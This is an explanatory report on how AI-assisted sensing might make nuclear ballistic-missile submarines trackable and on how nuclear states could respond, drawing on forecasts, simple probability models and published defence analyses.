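# How nuclear states might respond if AI made ballistic-missile submarines trackable

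## Why hidden submarines matter and what losing their cover would mean

A ballistic-missile submarine (SSBN) is a nuclear-powered submarine that carries long-range nuclear missiles and survives by staying hidden. Six states operate them: the United States, Russia, China, France, Britain and India. The submarines exist mainly to fire back after an enemy has struck, which they can do only if the enemy cannot find them first. Better sensors, combined with artificial intelligence (AI) that picks out faint signals in a noisy ocean, might one day let an opponent find and track them. How the nuclear states would respond depends on what the submarines do for them now and how much an attacker would have to achieve.

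Deterrence means dissuading opponents from an act by making the harm they would likely suffer outweigh what they would gain. A first strike is a nuclear attack meant to destroy an opponent's nuclear forces before they can be used, and a second strike is retaliation with whatever survived. Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, said in an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice organisation, that striking first is suicidal while each side can absorb an attack and still inflict unacceptable damage. Deterrence therefore depends more on how many warheads would survive an attack than on how many a state has. A state with thousands of exposed warheads could lose nearly all of them in one attack, while a state with a few dozen that nobody can find has a working deterrent.

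Losing this cover would matter in peacetime too. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, argued in the same interview that nuclear weapons limit how far one nuclear state can coerce another. The American economy is about 15 times the size of Russia's, yet Washington has limited leverage over Moscow on issues for which Russia's leaders would run a nuclear risk. If Russia lost its second-strike capability, that limit on coercion would disappear, even if no missile were ever launched.

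Military planners call the targeting of an opponent's weapons and their command systems, rather than its cities, counterforce. Strategists call a counterforce attack that destroys the whole arsenal a "splendid" first strike. According to Lalwani, an attacker could also defeat retaliation by disabling the networks that carry launch orders or by building missile defences good enough to stop the missiles fired in response. An attacker could combine these methods. If it expected to destroy most of an arsenal and intercept much of the rest, it would be pursuing damage limitation, which aims to reduce the harm of retaliation without preventing it altogether. Even imperfect tracking of submarines has some value for that purpose, which is one reason a defender might worry about tracking long before anyone could find every submarine.

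### Why the sea has been the safest place

A missile silo does not move, so an attacker can know its coordinates years in advance. Many missiles carry several warheads that can each hit a separate target. Kristensen and Korda (2026), in *World nuclear forces*, their chapter for the yearbook of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), point out that one such missile could knock out the missiles in up to ten silos. This gives an advantage to whoever fires first. Bombers on the ground are even more exposed. In June 2025 Ukrainian drones destroyed seven Russian Tu-95 bombers at two air bases, as Kristensen, Korda and colleagues report in *Russian nuclear weapons, 2026*. Mobile launchers, which are road or rail vehicles that carry a nuclear missile, are harder to target because they move and hide. Russia and China use large trucks, but these have to hide on land, where satellites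 can look for them.

Seawater blocks radar and almost all other electromagnetic radiation, so searchers must rely mainly on sound. The ocean is full of other sounds, and builders have spent decades making submarines quiet. American missile submarines also have tens of millions of square kilometres to hide in. In 2009 a British missile submarine, HMS *Vanguard*, and a French one, *Le Triomphant*, collided in the Atlantic. Tom Stefanick of the Brookings Institution cites the accident in *Undersea nuclear forces* (2025) as a sign of how hard nuclear submarines are to detect, even from another submarine.

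Stefanick assumes that satellites can detect any submarine in port, under repair or on the surface, so a second strike depends on how many are submerged at sea. The table below draws on Kristensen and Korda's estimates for January 2026. The American figure for boats at sea comes from *United States Nuclear Weapons 2026*, an annual survey of the US arsenal. For Russia and France, the table gives the number of boats not in overhaul, which is an upper limit on how many could be at sea.

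| State | Missile submarines | Usually at sea | Land-based missile launchers | Nuclear-capable aircraft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 14 | 8 to 10 | 400, all in silos | 65 bombers, plus fighters |
| Russia | 13 | At most about 11 | 324 intercontinental, in silos and mobile | 60 bombers, plus shorter-range aircraft |
| China | 6 | Near-continuous patrols | 475 intercontinental, about 100 intermediate-range | 20 bombers |
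| France | 4 | At most 3 | None | 50 fighters |
| Britain | 4 | 1 | None | None |
| India | 3 | 1, occasionally | 88 | 48 |
| Pakistan | None | None | 126 | 36 |
| Israel | None, but 5 diesel-electric boats may carry nuclear cruise missiles | No estimate | 50 | 50 |
| North Korea | None in service | None | Total uncertain | None listed |

The Chinese launchers outnumber the warheads available for them, and the estimate of Indian patrols is tentative. Nuclear states differ widely in how much they depend on submarines. SIPRI estimates that submarines carry all of Britain's operational warheads and about 83% of France's stockpile. It puts the share at about half for the United States, a fifth for Russia (over a third excluding its shorter-range weapons), 12% for China and 6% for India. If submarines became trackable, most of China's arsenal would be unaffected, but Britain, which keeps one boat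 on patrol, would have no other nuclear weapons to fall back on.

The American boats at sea also differ in readiness. *United States Nuclear Weapons 2026* estimates that four or five are on "hard alert" in their patrol areas and another four or five could reach full alert within hours or days. The boats carry an average of about 90 warheads each. Winter-Levy's figure of as many as 200 per boat is close to the original design's theoretical maximum of 192, with eight warheads on each of 24 missiles. Even with an average load, one surviving boat could devastate a large country.

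### From a detection to an attack

Navies routinely hunt submarines, mostly to protect ships. Strategic anti-submarine warfare has the narrower aim of being ready to destroy an opponent's missile submarines. It is also more demanding, because an attacker has to detect, identify, locate and follow each boat, then strike them all at nearly the same time.

Detection is a statistical judgement. Software compares what a sensor picks up with the background and reports either noise or a possible target. Making the software more sensitive lets it catch weaker signals but also produces more false alarms. Stefanick notes that a search over a large, noisy area involves thousands or millions of these judgements every hour. If the software made a million judgements an hour and wrongly reported a target once in every 100,000, searchers would get ten false alarms an hour and have to investigate each one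 or find a reason to ignore it.

A real contact may still turn out to be a decoy, a natural disturbance or some other vessel, so the searcher has to identify it and then locate it. Passive sonar, which only listens, gives the direction of a sound and at best a rough distance. Active sonar sends out a pulse and listens for the echo, but a submarine can usually hear the pulse from much farther away than the searcher can hear the echo, so the submarine has a chance to escape.

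A searcher with a perfect sensor can be certain of finding a stationary target by sweeping the area in parallel strips, but a moving submarine may enter a strip that has already been covered. The usual model gives the chance of detecting a moving submarine after time *t* as 1 − e^(−*t*/*T*), where *T* is the time one full sweep takes. After one sweep the chance is 63%. Stefanick gives about three times as long as the sweep to reach 95%, and more than four times as long to reach 99%. Doubling the sensor's reach would halve *T*, but the chance of detection would still never reach 100%.

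Suppose an attacker learns a submarine's exact position and then loses contact. If the submarine can travel at speed *v* in any direction, then after time *t* it may be anywhere in a circle of area π(*vt*)². At 5 knots, a slow and quiet speed for such a vessel, the circle covers about 79 square nautical miles after one hour. Because the area grows with the square of the time, after ten hours it covers about 7,850 square nautical miles, slightly more than the area of Sicily. Coastlines, shallow water and knowledge of the crew's habits would shrink the circle somewhat, and any error in the first position would enlarge it.

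A submarine is trackable only when an attacker can locate it continuously and precisely enough to attack on command. One detection, or even one a day, is not enough. If a weapon aimed at a submarine's last known position can find and destroy it anywhere within two nautical miles, a boat moving at 5 knots can be out of range 24 minutes after it was located. The weapon's journey uses up part of that time. A satellite that passed overhead every ten hours might record many past positions without providing a usable target.

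Repeated contacts help only if the attacker can link them correctly. Tracking software connects successive contacts into a path that a submarine could have followed. False alarms can also form such paths, and a false track looks just like a real one. Stefanick describes a threshold, different for each system, beyond which false alarms are so dense that tracking fails even with unlimited computing power. Giving AI more computing power would not overcome this limit, because it cannot supply a signal that the sensors never collected.

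An attack submarine can avoid the search by picking up a missile boat as it leaves port and following it. To keep up unheard, it generally needs to be quieter than the missile boat and able to move faster without giving itself away. Stefanick doubts that uncrewed vehicles could do this job in the next decade or two, because they lack a submarine's endurance and may reveal themselves when they communicate. A beacon on the missile boat's hull would in theory remove the need to follow it, but the defender would be able to hear any signal strong enough to be useful.

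The last step is the strike, and a partial success may be worse than none. An attacker who sinks one submarine will have warned the others within a day, and may have started a nuclear war with most of the enemy's missiles still at sea. Winter-Levy compared the task to searching a haystack for needles and having to find every one at the same moment. The attacker would also have to hit silos, mobile launchers and bombers at about the same time.

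### The odds against a whole fleet

Destroying every submarine at sea is much harder than destroying one. If *n* boats are at sea and each has the same independent chance *q* of being destroyed, the chance that the attacker destroys all of them is *q*^*n*. A *q* of 0.9 is generous to the attacker, since it requires each of the five steps to work about 98% of the time. Even then, the attacker's chance of success falls from 90% against one boat to 43% against eight, the low end of the usual American number at sea. That leaves a 57% chance that at least one boat survives with its 90 or so warheads.

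To get back to a 90% chance of success against all eight boats, the attacker would need a *q* of about 98.7% for each. A 99% chance would require nearly 99.9%. On these assumptions, a few extra boats at sea make a fleet much safer, and it can tolerate considerable progress in detection.

The assumption that submarine losses are independent holds when each boat is lost through its own bad luck, such as a noisy pump or a chance encounter with an enemy submarine. A breakthrough in sensing could make losses correlated. If a new method detected a feature that all boats of a class share, such as their wake or magnetic field, it would threaten the whole class at once.

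In the extreme case, a new method has a 90% chance of working and exposing every boat, and a 10% chance of failing and exposing none. Each boat still has a 90% chance of being destroyed, as before, but the chance of losing all eight rises from 43% to 90%. In a milder case, each boat has a 98% chance of being lost if the method works and an 18% chance if it fails. The average for a single boat is again 90%, and the chance of losing all eight is about 77%. For any given average *q*, a shared cause of this kind makes the chance of losing the whole fleet higher than *q*^*n*.

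There is a Cold War precedent. From the 1960s to the 1980s, Soviet submarines were noisier than American ones, and many had to pass through narrow waters, most famously the gap between Greenland, Iceland and Britain. These weaknesses affected the whole fleet. Admiral David Jeremiah, a former commander of the US Pacific Fleet, later told interviewers that the Americans could count the Soviet missile boats and "know exactly where they were", whether in harbour or on patrol. Stefanick quotes him and considers it very unlikely that the United States will regain so large an acoustic advantage over Russia or China. This is one officer's recollection, and no war tested it. Still, it describes an American commander who believed he could threaten the whole Soviet missile fleet at very short notice, which is close to the correlated case.

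Correlation also ought to trouble an attacker, because it makes total failure far more likely. With eight independent boats and *q* = 0.9, the chance that all of them survive is one in a hundred million. In the all-or-nothing case it is one in ten, and eight boats with about 720 warheads are then free to retaliate. The attacker's decision depends on how far its leaders trust one method that nobody has tried in war. Lalwani asked 80,000 Hours listeners to imagine telling a president that an AI system knew with complete certainty where all of China's nuclear weapons were, and to consider whether he would believe it.

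### Fear comes before proof

A president might well doubt that the tracking method works, and the first strike might never come. But states respond to vulnerabilities they fear as well as to proven ones. An attacker would need to be almost sure that the method works before striking, while the other state needs only to suspect that it might before building new weapons or changing its launch plans.

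Russia has been spending on nuclear modernisation for years, partly, according to Kristensen and colleagues, because its leaders have long been convinced that American missile defence poses a real future risk to their ability to retaliate. Prestige and the wish to match the United States also drive the programme. Kristensen and Korda list several reasons why nuclear states in general modernise, from ageing weapons to corporate lobbying, and judge that the most important may be the wish to keep a secure second strike as rivals improve their offences and defences.

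A government that waited for firm evidence that an enemy could follow its submarines might then spend a decade exposed, because new ones take years to build. Russia's Borei-class missile submarines have taken an average of eight years from keel-laying to delivery. American builders started on the first Columbia-class submarine in October 2020, and its first patrol will come no earlier than 2031.

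A government may never get proof that its missile submarines can be tracked. An attacker who could track them would have strong reason to keep that secret, and a crew being followed may notice nothing. Harmless activity can also look threatening, because a navy hunting attack submarines in wartime uses much the same ships and sensors, often in the same waters, as one hunting missile submarines. A government may therefore take expensive or dangerous steps to protect submarines that are already safe, or do nothing about submarines that an enemy has been following for months.

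## How likely trackable submarines are, and how the change might arrive

Some forecasters think the oceans might become transparent in the mid-2030s, while others don't expect it within the coming decades. They disagree about the technology and about what "transparent" means. Some use the word to mean that searchers can detect a submarine, and others to mean that an attacker could destroy a whole fleet.

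### What AI adds to the search

Sonar engineers describe passive detection as a sum in decibels, a logarithmic measure of loudness:

signal excess = source level − transmission loss − − detection threshold

The source level is how loud the submarine is, and the transmission loss is how much its sound weakens on the way to the sensor. Array gain is the benefit of combining many underwater microphones. The detection threshold is how far the signal must stand out from the remaining noise before an operator or a program can recognise it. If the total is above zero, the searcher has a better-than-even chance of detecting the submarine.

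AI mainly lowers the detection threshold. Even a quiet submarine emits some steady tones from its machinery. A neural network trained on recordings may recognise patterns too faint or irregular for a human analyst, and it can monitor every channel at once. Where sound spreads evenly in all directions, a 6-decibel improvement doubles a fixed sensor's range and quadruples the area it covers. Making the next class of submarine 6 decibels quieter would cancel that gain.

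The US Navy tested such a system near Hawaii in July 2026, as Peck (2026) reports in *US Navy tests AI-powered submarine hunter*. Helicopters dropped floating listening devices called sonobuoys, and software from the arms manufacturer Lockheed Martin helped their crews identify targets. When the system detected a new sound, operators on the ground labelled it, retrained the model and sent an update to the helicopter. Lockheed says that each retraining takes less than five minutes and that a crew can now manage eight sonobuoy feeds, twice as many as before. These gains are useful, but neither figure measures how far away the system can detect a quiet submarine.

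The model also needs recordings to learn from. *Angle-distance decomposition based on deep learning for active sonar detection* (2025) attributes a shortage of underwater data to cost, slow collection and security rules. Its researchers first trained their model on sounds recorded in air. *Deep learning for echo sounder data* (Malde, 2026) describes the results of deep learning on data from echo sounders, which scientists use to study marine life, as "rather modest", and attributes this partly to a lack of good shared data sets. Navies have secret libraries of submarine sounds that are presumably much better than anything public, but they get few chances to record a rival's newest missile submarine, which patrols alone and slowly.

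AI can also combine data from many sensors. If two sensors each give a false alarm in one of every hundred readings, for unrelated reasons, both will give a false alarm together only once in 10,000 readings. But requiring both to agree also means missing more real submarines. If each sensor has a 50% chance of detecting a boat, both will detect it only 25% of the time. Fusion software can do better by combining evidence from all the sensors, including readings too weak to trigger an alarm on their own. Britain's Atlantic Net, a £90 million project to track Russian submarines, will combine underwater sensors and uncrewed vessels with AI analysis. Schuler (2026), in *UK Launches 'Atlantic Net' to Track Russian Submarines and Protect Undersea Cables*, reports that the government expects it to be operational in 2027.

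A third use is directing uncrewed vehicles. Radio barely penetrates seawater, so a submerged vehicle often must decide for itself where to search and whether a contact is worth following. AI can help with those decisions, but it cannot give the vehicle more energy or a faster link to shore. Bruce Jones of the Brookings Institution says in *Underwater arms race puts US naval supremacy at risk* (O'Connor, 2026) that just crossing the Atlantic or Pacific uses up much of a large vehicle's space, energy and computing power. The US Navy's Orca vehicle is about five years late. China displayed two very large underwater vehicles at a parade in September 2025, although Jones warns that outsiders cannot tell whether they work.

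Communication delays matter most at the end of a search. *A Stable Nuclear Future?* (2019) points out that even a brief interruption in data could make a searcher lose a missile submarine, and that the submarine's crew can take countermeasures while the attacking ship or aircraft is on its way.

### Magnetic, quantum and satellite detection

Some analysts expect sensors that do not depend on sound to make quiet submarines easier to find. 19FortyFive's *No Place to Hide* lists signs they might detect, including a hull's magnetic field, waves, trails of warmer water, and glowing organisms in a submarine's wake. *Quantum, Diplomacy, and Geopolitics* (2025) suggests that quantum sensors, which use the behaviour of atoms or superconducting circuits to measure very weak fields, could negate the stealth submarines have relied on for decades.

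Distance severely limits magnetic detection. A submarine's magnetic field weakens with roughly the cube of distance, so an instrument a thousand times as sensitive would reach only ten times as far. It would also pick up more of the natural variation in the Earth's field. *Quantum Technology for Military Applications* (2021) cites an expected range of 6 kilometres for one kind of superconducting magnetometer. One such sensor would cover about 113 square kilometres. Covering 10 million square kilometres of ocean, a fraction of the area American missile submarines can use, would take nearly 90,000 sensors, even if their coverage fitted together without gaps or overlaps. The same survey notes that sonar can reach farther and cites a judgement that quantum technology will have little effect on missile submarines.

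Satellites cover large areas easily, but their radar cannot penetrate water, so it would have to pick out a submerged submarine's faint surface wake among waves from wind and ships. Lasers penetrate farther. *Transparent Oceans?* (Bradbury, Bainbridge and colleagues, 2020) reports that a Chinese research programme aims to find submarines as deep as 500 metres with lasers on satellites, but no demonstration has shown that it can.

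### The forecasts and how their makers reached them

The best-known forecast of transparent oceans is in a study Bradbury and colleagues wrote for the Australian National University (ANU). Sanchez (2026) makes the best-argued case against it in *Seeing Through "Transparent Oceans"*, published in the journal *International Security*. David Stupples of City St George's, University of London, is more optimistic about sensing than either. An analysis of undersea warfare from the Hoover Institution, an American think tank, falls in between. Bruce Jones and David Victor consider the physical limits on AI at sea in Brookings' *AI below the waterline* (2026).

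| Source | Forecast | Method |
|---|---|---|
| Stupples, City St George's | Oceans may become transparent by the 2030s | Argument from what AI could do with many linked sensors |
| Hoover Institution | New sensors and drones might transform submarine operations in the late 2030s and 2040s | Policy analysis |
| Bradbury and colleagues | 80% chance of transparent oceans by the 2050s | Expert judgements combined in a probability model |
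| Jones and Victor, Brookings | Seas far from transparent for now | Analysis of physical limits |
| Sanchez | Threat to missile submarines highly unlikely in the coming decades | Rough calculations for each technology |

The ANU team held a workshop in May 2019 and chose ten factors that might affect transparency, such as batteries, underwater communication, ocean geography and countermeasures. They gave every outcome an initial probability of 50% and estimated how strongly each factor would influence the others. Then they scored what each of 16 papers and reports implied about the factors. A program called Intelfuze combined these inputs using subjective logic, a form of probability that also tracks how uncertain each estimate is.

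With every factor included, the model gave an 80% chance of transparent oceans. The chance rose to 88% when the researchers assumed no progress in countermeasures, and fell to 71% when they removed Western navies' geographical advantages. They treat the 71% figure as the chance that the West's adversaries could detect Western submarines. They conclude that hiding may become an "insuperable" task, because better countermeasures reduced the probability by only eight percentage points.

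These results depend heavily on the team's inputs. The team drew 26 scores from the literature on sensing and supporting technologies. Of these, 23 were 90% and the other three were 65%, so the team gave the model no evidence that any of these technologies might fall short. Two reports on undersea warfare supplied 11 of the scores. The team also counted a paper on identifying sharks from DNA in seawater as strong evidence that new sensors would detect the next generation of quiet submarines. Elizabeth Williams, a member of the team, calls the model "inherently subjective" in *Will science and technology make the oceans transparent?* and expects the team to revise it as technology develops.

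The study also counts an ocean as transparent if sensors can detect submarines in it. Tracking them well enough to attack is harder, so even if the 80% estimate is right, the chance of trackable submarines is lower, and probably much lower.

In a talk on the research, *Assessing the SSBN Detection Capabilities of Emerging Technologies*, Sanchez described estimating, to an order of magnitude, how much each technology could improve detection. He found that quantum sensors and advanced acoustic sensors do not address the problems that currently limit detection, and that satellites and lasers would need advances far beyond what seems plausible in the foreseeable future. Only AI applied to passive sonar offered a real improvement, and the published results suggested gradual progress. Stefanick doubts that uncrewed vehicles will be able to trail missile submarines in the next decade or two, and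 adds that hunting the American ones would require enormous spending for a highly uncertain outcome.

For the next couple of decades, Sanchez's approach deserves more weight, because he ties each conclusion to a physical or engineering limit that others can check. Its main weakness is that he used unclassified literature, and navies do not publish their best results. The ANU team looked further ahead and allowed for discoveries that nobody has thought of yet. That is reasonable for the 2050s, but it makes the forecast very hard to test.

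### The simulation that gave submarines a 5% chance

In August 2025 a team led by Meng Hao of the China Helicopter Research and Development Institute published a simulation in the journal *Electronics Optics & Control*. The simulated system combined data from helicopter-dropped sonar buoys, underwater sensors and radar with measurements of water temperature and salinity, then recommended actions to the people running the search. Chen reported in *AI could cut a submarine's survival chance to 5%* that only one submarine in 20 would escape detection and attack. According to DW's *Could Chinese AI threaten Western submarines?* (2025), the system located its target in about 95% of runs, even when the submarine zigzagged or released decoys.

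Edward Black and Sidharth Kaushal of the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank, examined the claim in RUSI's *Chinese Submarine Warfare* (2025). The simulated defender had several linked layers of active and passive sensors, and presumably detailed data on the sounds of the submarines it was hunting. Black and Kaushal see no evidence that China has developed and tested the necessary sensors and communications to that standard. Even with these, China would have to install a great deal of equipment in the search area. They therefore expect the method to work mainly in waters China already controls and in narrow passages.

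This makes the simulation more relevant to American attack submarines near Taiwan than to American missile submarines, which can stay thousands of kilometres away. A helicopter's buoys are useful only close to a submarine, and in the open Pacific getting close is the main difficulty. Even if the 5% figure did apply there, some deterrent would remain. If an attacker had a 95% chance of destroying each of the eight boats, and the losses were independent, it would have a 66% chance of destroying them all. That leaves about a one-in-three chance that at least one would survive to retaliate.

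Paul Schmitt of the US Naval War College told DW that AI could make submarine hunting more successful, but he thought a fully integrated system looked optimistic. The simulation still shows how such a network might behave if built, and China is building parts of one. Erickson's (2026) statement to a US congressional commission on China describes China's growing system of seabed sensors, uncrewed vehicles, surveillance ships and patrol aircraft.

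### Warmer seas and faster science

Unlike most forecasts, which treat the ocean as unchanging, *Climate Change and Military Power* accounts for changes in the water's temperature and salinity. It simulates how sound travels in 1970–1999 and in 2070–2099. Transmission loss rises in most of the areas studied, which shortens the range of sonar. The largest effect is in the North Atlantic beyond the Bay of Biscay, where detecting submarines by sound could become significantly harder. The increase is moderate in the Greenland Sea, the Sea of Japan and the Philippine Sea, and modest near Tenerife, with no significant increase in the South China Sea.

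If these results hold, warming will help British and French submarines in the North Atlantic more than Chinese ones close to home. It will also help Russian submarines that enter the Atlantic. But the effect is probably too slow to settle the argument, since the simulations' second period begins 20 years after the ANU team's date of the 2050s. The simulations also assume that other conditions stay the same, and they cover only sound.

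*AI and International Security* (Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the AI company OpenAI, describes a scenario in which, by 2030, AI makes undersea sensing advance ten times as fast as before. By 2040, the field would have made as much progress as in a century at the old rate. The United States plans to build twelve Columbia-class missile submarines. Before the last one was first deployed, sensing would be 50 years ahead of what planners might have expected at the end of that submarine's service life.

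Pruet and colleagues present this as an illustration and do not predict dates. They report that the case for AI substantially advancing science is getting stronger, but that researchers have rarely measured the effect. The most striking recent evidence is a letter about AI research itself, which more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies signed in July 2026. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, takes the letter to mean that these companies are close to fully automating AI research.

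A program can test thousands of changes to another program overnight, but a team developing a new submarine sensor has to build it, take it to sea and try it against a real submarine. If AI left a share *f* of a project's original time untouched, it could speed up the whole project by a factor of at most 1/*f*, even if it made all the other work instantaneous. A tenfold speed-up would require manufacturing, sea trials and similar tasks to take up no more than 10% of the original time. If they took up 40%, the limit would be two and a half times. AI could reduce *f* by replacing some trials with simulations, but simulating the ocean also requires measurements from the ocean.

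AI might also help track submarines by discovering better materials. Pruet and colleagues point to superconductors that work at higher temperatures, which would make very sensitive magnetic sensors easier to use at sea. AI-assisted searches for such superconductors looked promising in February 2026 but had produced no confirmed breakthrough.

Faster research would weaken Sanchez's case against satellites and lasers more than his case against quantum sensors. He rejects satellites and lasers because they need implausibly large advances, which would become more plausible if a century of progress happened in a decade. His objection to quantum sensors is that they do not solve the problem that limits detection, and faster work on the same sensors would not change that. The evidence so far gives little reason to expect a tenfold speed-up in undersea sensing as a whole by 2030. A large speed-up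 in sonar software is much more plausible, because AI can do more of that work without anyone going to sea, and Sanchez already expects AI to help with it.

### Four ways the change could differ

To decide how to respond, a government would need to know when its submarines became trackable, how much of its fleet was exposed, who could track those submarines, how quickly the change had happened and whether anyone had noticed.

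The change could be partial or complete. Sensors are easier to concentrate near coasts and in narrow passages, and RUSI doubts that China could achieve the same density of sensors outside well-defined areas. Noisy submarines would also become vulnerable before quiet ones. A government facing partial exposure could send its boats to other waters, replace the noisiest ones or keep more boats at sea. If an enemy could track submarines in every ocean, moving the boats or adding a few more would help little, and the government would need to defend them or put more of its warheads on land or aircraft. A government that prepared for complete exposure when the exposure was only partial might give up a fleet that still worked.

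A second difference is whether one side or both can track the other's submarines. The ANU team expects any sufficiently advanced state to be able to find submarines by the 2050s, but one state could get there years earlier. That state would have little reason to bargain away its advantage, so the exposed state would have to protect itself by building different forces or preparing to launch sooner. If both sides are exposed, each has something to offer in a negotiation, which makes arms control more attractive. But each also has a new reason to fear the other in a crisis, because either might think it could win by attacking first.

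Change could also be gradual or sudden. If sonar improves by a decibel or two every few years, shipbuilders have time to build quieter submarines and Stefanick's countermeasures have time to work. After a sudden change, a government could do only what takes days or weeks, such as sending more submarines to sea or putting its other nuclear forces on higher alert. New hardware usually arrives slowly, one ship or sensor at a time, but new software could reach every sensor in a network within hours. In the American test near Hawaii, operators updated a system in the middle of an exercise.

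Pruet and colleagues argue that, with AI in general, a state that is falling behind has less reason to attack if its rival's advantage grows slowly, because it loses little by waiting. If it expects the rival to gain a decisive advantage suddenly, attacking first may look less dangerous than waiting. The same reasoning could apply to a state that expects to lose its hidden submarines before it can replace them.

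Finally, the change could be visible or secret. *Passive Sonar Sensor Placement for Undersea Surveillance* (2025) notes that passive sensors give off no sound for a submarine to detect, but building a large network of them leaves signs, such as government contracts, cable-laying ships and places for vehicles to recharge. According to Asia Times, China's "Transparent Ocean" system relies on undersea cables and docking hubs, along with satellites, uncrewed boats and a main data centre. Outsiders can study such a network for weaknesses, as Chinese experts have already done with the American one, Peck (2025) reports in *China's military wants to target US undersea sensor network*. A state that can see a network can avoid it, attack it or ask for limits on it.

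Better processing of existing data leaves no such signs. A navy could install a new model and find submarines in recordings from sensors that have been on the seabed for years. Rivals would see the same cables and ships as before. States have kept technical advances secret before. Pruet and colleagues recall that British intelligence discovered public-key cryptography, which now protects much of the internet's traffic, years before others described it openly.

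A government worried about a secret advance would have to act before observing it. It could keep several kinds of nuclear force so that one discovery would not expose them all, and regularly test its submarines against the best software its researchers could produce. Such tests might reveal a weakness, but not whether a rival had also found it. An inspection agreement would face the same difficulty, because inspectors can count seabed sensors much more easily than they can establish what another navy's software can detect.

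## Keeping submarines hidden or defended at sea

A government that fears for its missile submarines can try to make them harder to track while keeping its existing boats, missiles and crews in service. Because an attacker has to complete every step from detection to strike, the defender needs to disrupt only one and can choose whichever is cheapest.

### Spoiling each step of the hunt

Builders make submarines harder to detect by isolating the machinery from the hull and redesigning propellers to reduce noise, and by adding coatings that absorb sonar pulses. In *Invisible nuclear-armed submarines, or transparent oceans*, the naval analyst Owen Cote (2019) put the expected cost of America's Columbia class at about $128 billion, or more than $10 billion for each of the twelve planned boats. Stefanick expects further quieting to shorten detection ranges only slightly over the next 20 years,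 because the best boats are already so quiet and the oceans are getting noisier. Quieting also does little to reduce a boat's wake or magnetic field, so it would not help much against a sensor that relied on either.

Slowing down to stay quiet costs far less. Chinese naval researchers cited by Stefanick estimated that in the Miyako Strait, between the Japanese islands of Okinawa and Miyako, an American array towed behind a ship could detect the general noise of a slow submarine at 1 to 3 kilometres and that of a fast one at 3 to 46 kilometres. But a slow submarine takes longer to reach its patrol area. It is also easier to find again after a detection, because halving its speed cuts the area it could have reached in a given time by three-quarters.

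A defender can also hide a quiet boat by making the sea around it louder. Underwater loudspeakers can drown out its sound, and jammers can interrupt the links that sensors use to share data, which makes it harder to combine separate detections into a track. Jammers can also flood a radar satellite with noise or feed it false targets, although making those targets convincing requires knowing the satellite's position very precisely. The equipment is cheap compared with a submarine, but underwater noise hampers the defender's own listening and can reveal roughly where an enemy should search.

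Decoys make submarines harder to identify. The simplest is an underwater loudspeaker that plays a recording of a real submarine on a loop. High frequencies might expose the fake, but in shallow water they fade with distance. Russia's Rubin design bureau advertises an uncrewed vehicle called Surrogat that imitates a submarine and has a range of about 1,400 kilometres, though outsiders cannot confirm how well it works. Stefanick thinks generative AI could produce better fakes, but he does not expect a dramatic improvement because plain recordings already work fairly well. However, playing a recording gives the enemy a sample of a sound that navies work hard to keep secret.

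The value of decoys depends on how much of the hunter's time they waste. If a hunter meets λ false contacts per hour of searching and spends τ hours checking each one, the whole search takes 1 + λτ times as long. For example, if the hunter met one decoy every 50 hours of searching and took 50 hours to rule it out, the hunt would take twice as long. If λτ is far below one, as it would be with a handful of decoys scattered across the Pacific, the decoys would barely slow the hunter down.

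Escorts make it harder to follow a missile submarine. Ships, aircraft and attack submarines can sweep the water behind it as it leaves port, a practice that Cold War analysts called "delousing". They have only a small area to search, because a follower has to stay close behind. A crew that does not know whether it is being followed can also pass over a field of friendly sensors, so that they can detect any follower. Escorts doing this work are unavailable for other missions, and in peacetime they can harass a foreign submarine but not sink it.

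Sending more boats to sea makes it harder to strike the whole fleet at once, but keeping each extra boat on patrol takes several submarines, because the others are in maintenance or training. Zhu Chenghu, a retired Chinese general, argued that China should keep three to five missile boats on patrol at all times. Tong Zhao calculates in *Tides of Change* (2018) that this would take a fleet of about eight to fifteen. China has six missile boats. In a crisis, a navy can send out the boats it has in port, but enemy attack submarines may be waiting outside, and a mass departure can look like preparation for war.

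### Why new sensors may help the defender more

Russia and China combine many of these measures in bastions, defended sea areas near home where they keep their missile submarines. Russia's bastions are probably in the Barents and Kara Seas and the Sea of Okhotsk. China is thought to use the South China Sea, the Yellow Sea and perhaps the shallow Bohai Gulf.

Stefanick argues that better sensors will protect submarines in waters close to home more than they threaten them, because sensors are easier to install and maintain there. The defender can connect them to shore by cable, repair them from nearby ports and recharge its underwater vehicles at docking stations. Its aircraft can search under the protection of land-based air defences. The defender can also use active sonar freely, placing loud transmitters apart from silent receivers so that an intruder hears the pulse but cannot tell where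 the receivers are. A foreign attack submarine has to stay quiet, carry its own sensors and avoid minefields that the defender may control remotely.

AI should add to the defender's advantage, because the defender can collect better training data than a visiting submarine could. Its fixed sensors record the same stretch of water for years, and it knows which sounds came from its own vessels.

Stefanick describes the contest as two simultaneous searches, in which a hunter looks for a missile boat while the defender's sensors look for the hunter. If the hunter would take an average of 60 days to find its target and the sensors would take an average of 20 days to find the hunter, the chance that the sensors succeed first is (1/20) ÷ (1/20 + 1/60), or 75%. If five hunters each looked for a different boat, all five would find their targets before being found only about once in a thousand attempts.

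He also estimates how long a hunt would take without interference. In his example, ten American attack submarines search 3 million square kilometres for five missile boats. Each boat keeps to its own fifth of the area, and the hunters know the boundaries. They travel at 10 kilometres an hour, detect every boat that comes within 10 kilometres and never have a false alarm. Even so, they have only about a 10% chance of finding all five boats within 60 days, and a 77% chance within 180 days. The table applies the same formula to some of the defender's options.

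| Change to the hunt | All boats found within 60 days | All boats found within 180 days |
|---|---|---|
| None (five boats) | 10% | 77% |
| Quieter boats halve the detection range | 1% | 28% |
| Decoys double the search time | 1% | 28% |
| Ten boats in the same area | 1% | 60% |
| All three changes | Below 0.1% | 0.2% |

Modest measures are therefore powerful in combination. The figures also overstate the hunters' success, because they count every boat found at any point. To destroy the fleet in one attack, the hunters would have to keep following the first boat until they had found the last. Sending ten submarines into the Russian bastions and ten into the Chinese ones would also use 20 of the roughly 50 attack submarines the United States had in 2022. The navy would want many of them elsewhere, especially in a war over Taiwan.

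The argument is weaker if attack submarines can wait outside a port instead of searching for their targets, which Stefanick considers the most plausible way to threaten a fleet. He replies that a defender can most easily concentrate its sensors in the approaches to its ports. He also assumes that the United States, Russia and China will improve their sensors at roughly the same pace. If faster research put one of them a decade ahead, the defender's advantage near home might not make up the difference. An enemy could also attack the sensors before sending in its submarines.

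### A fleet without a bastion

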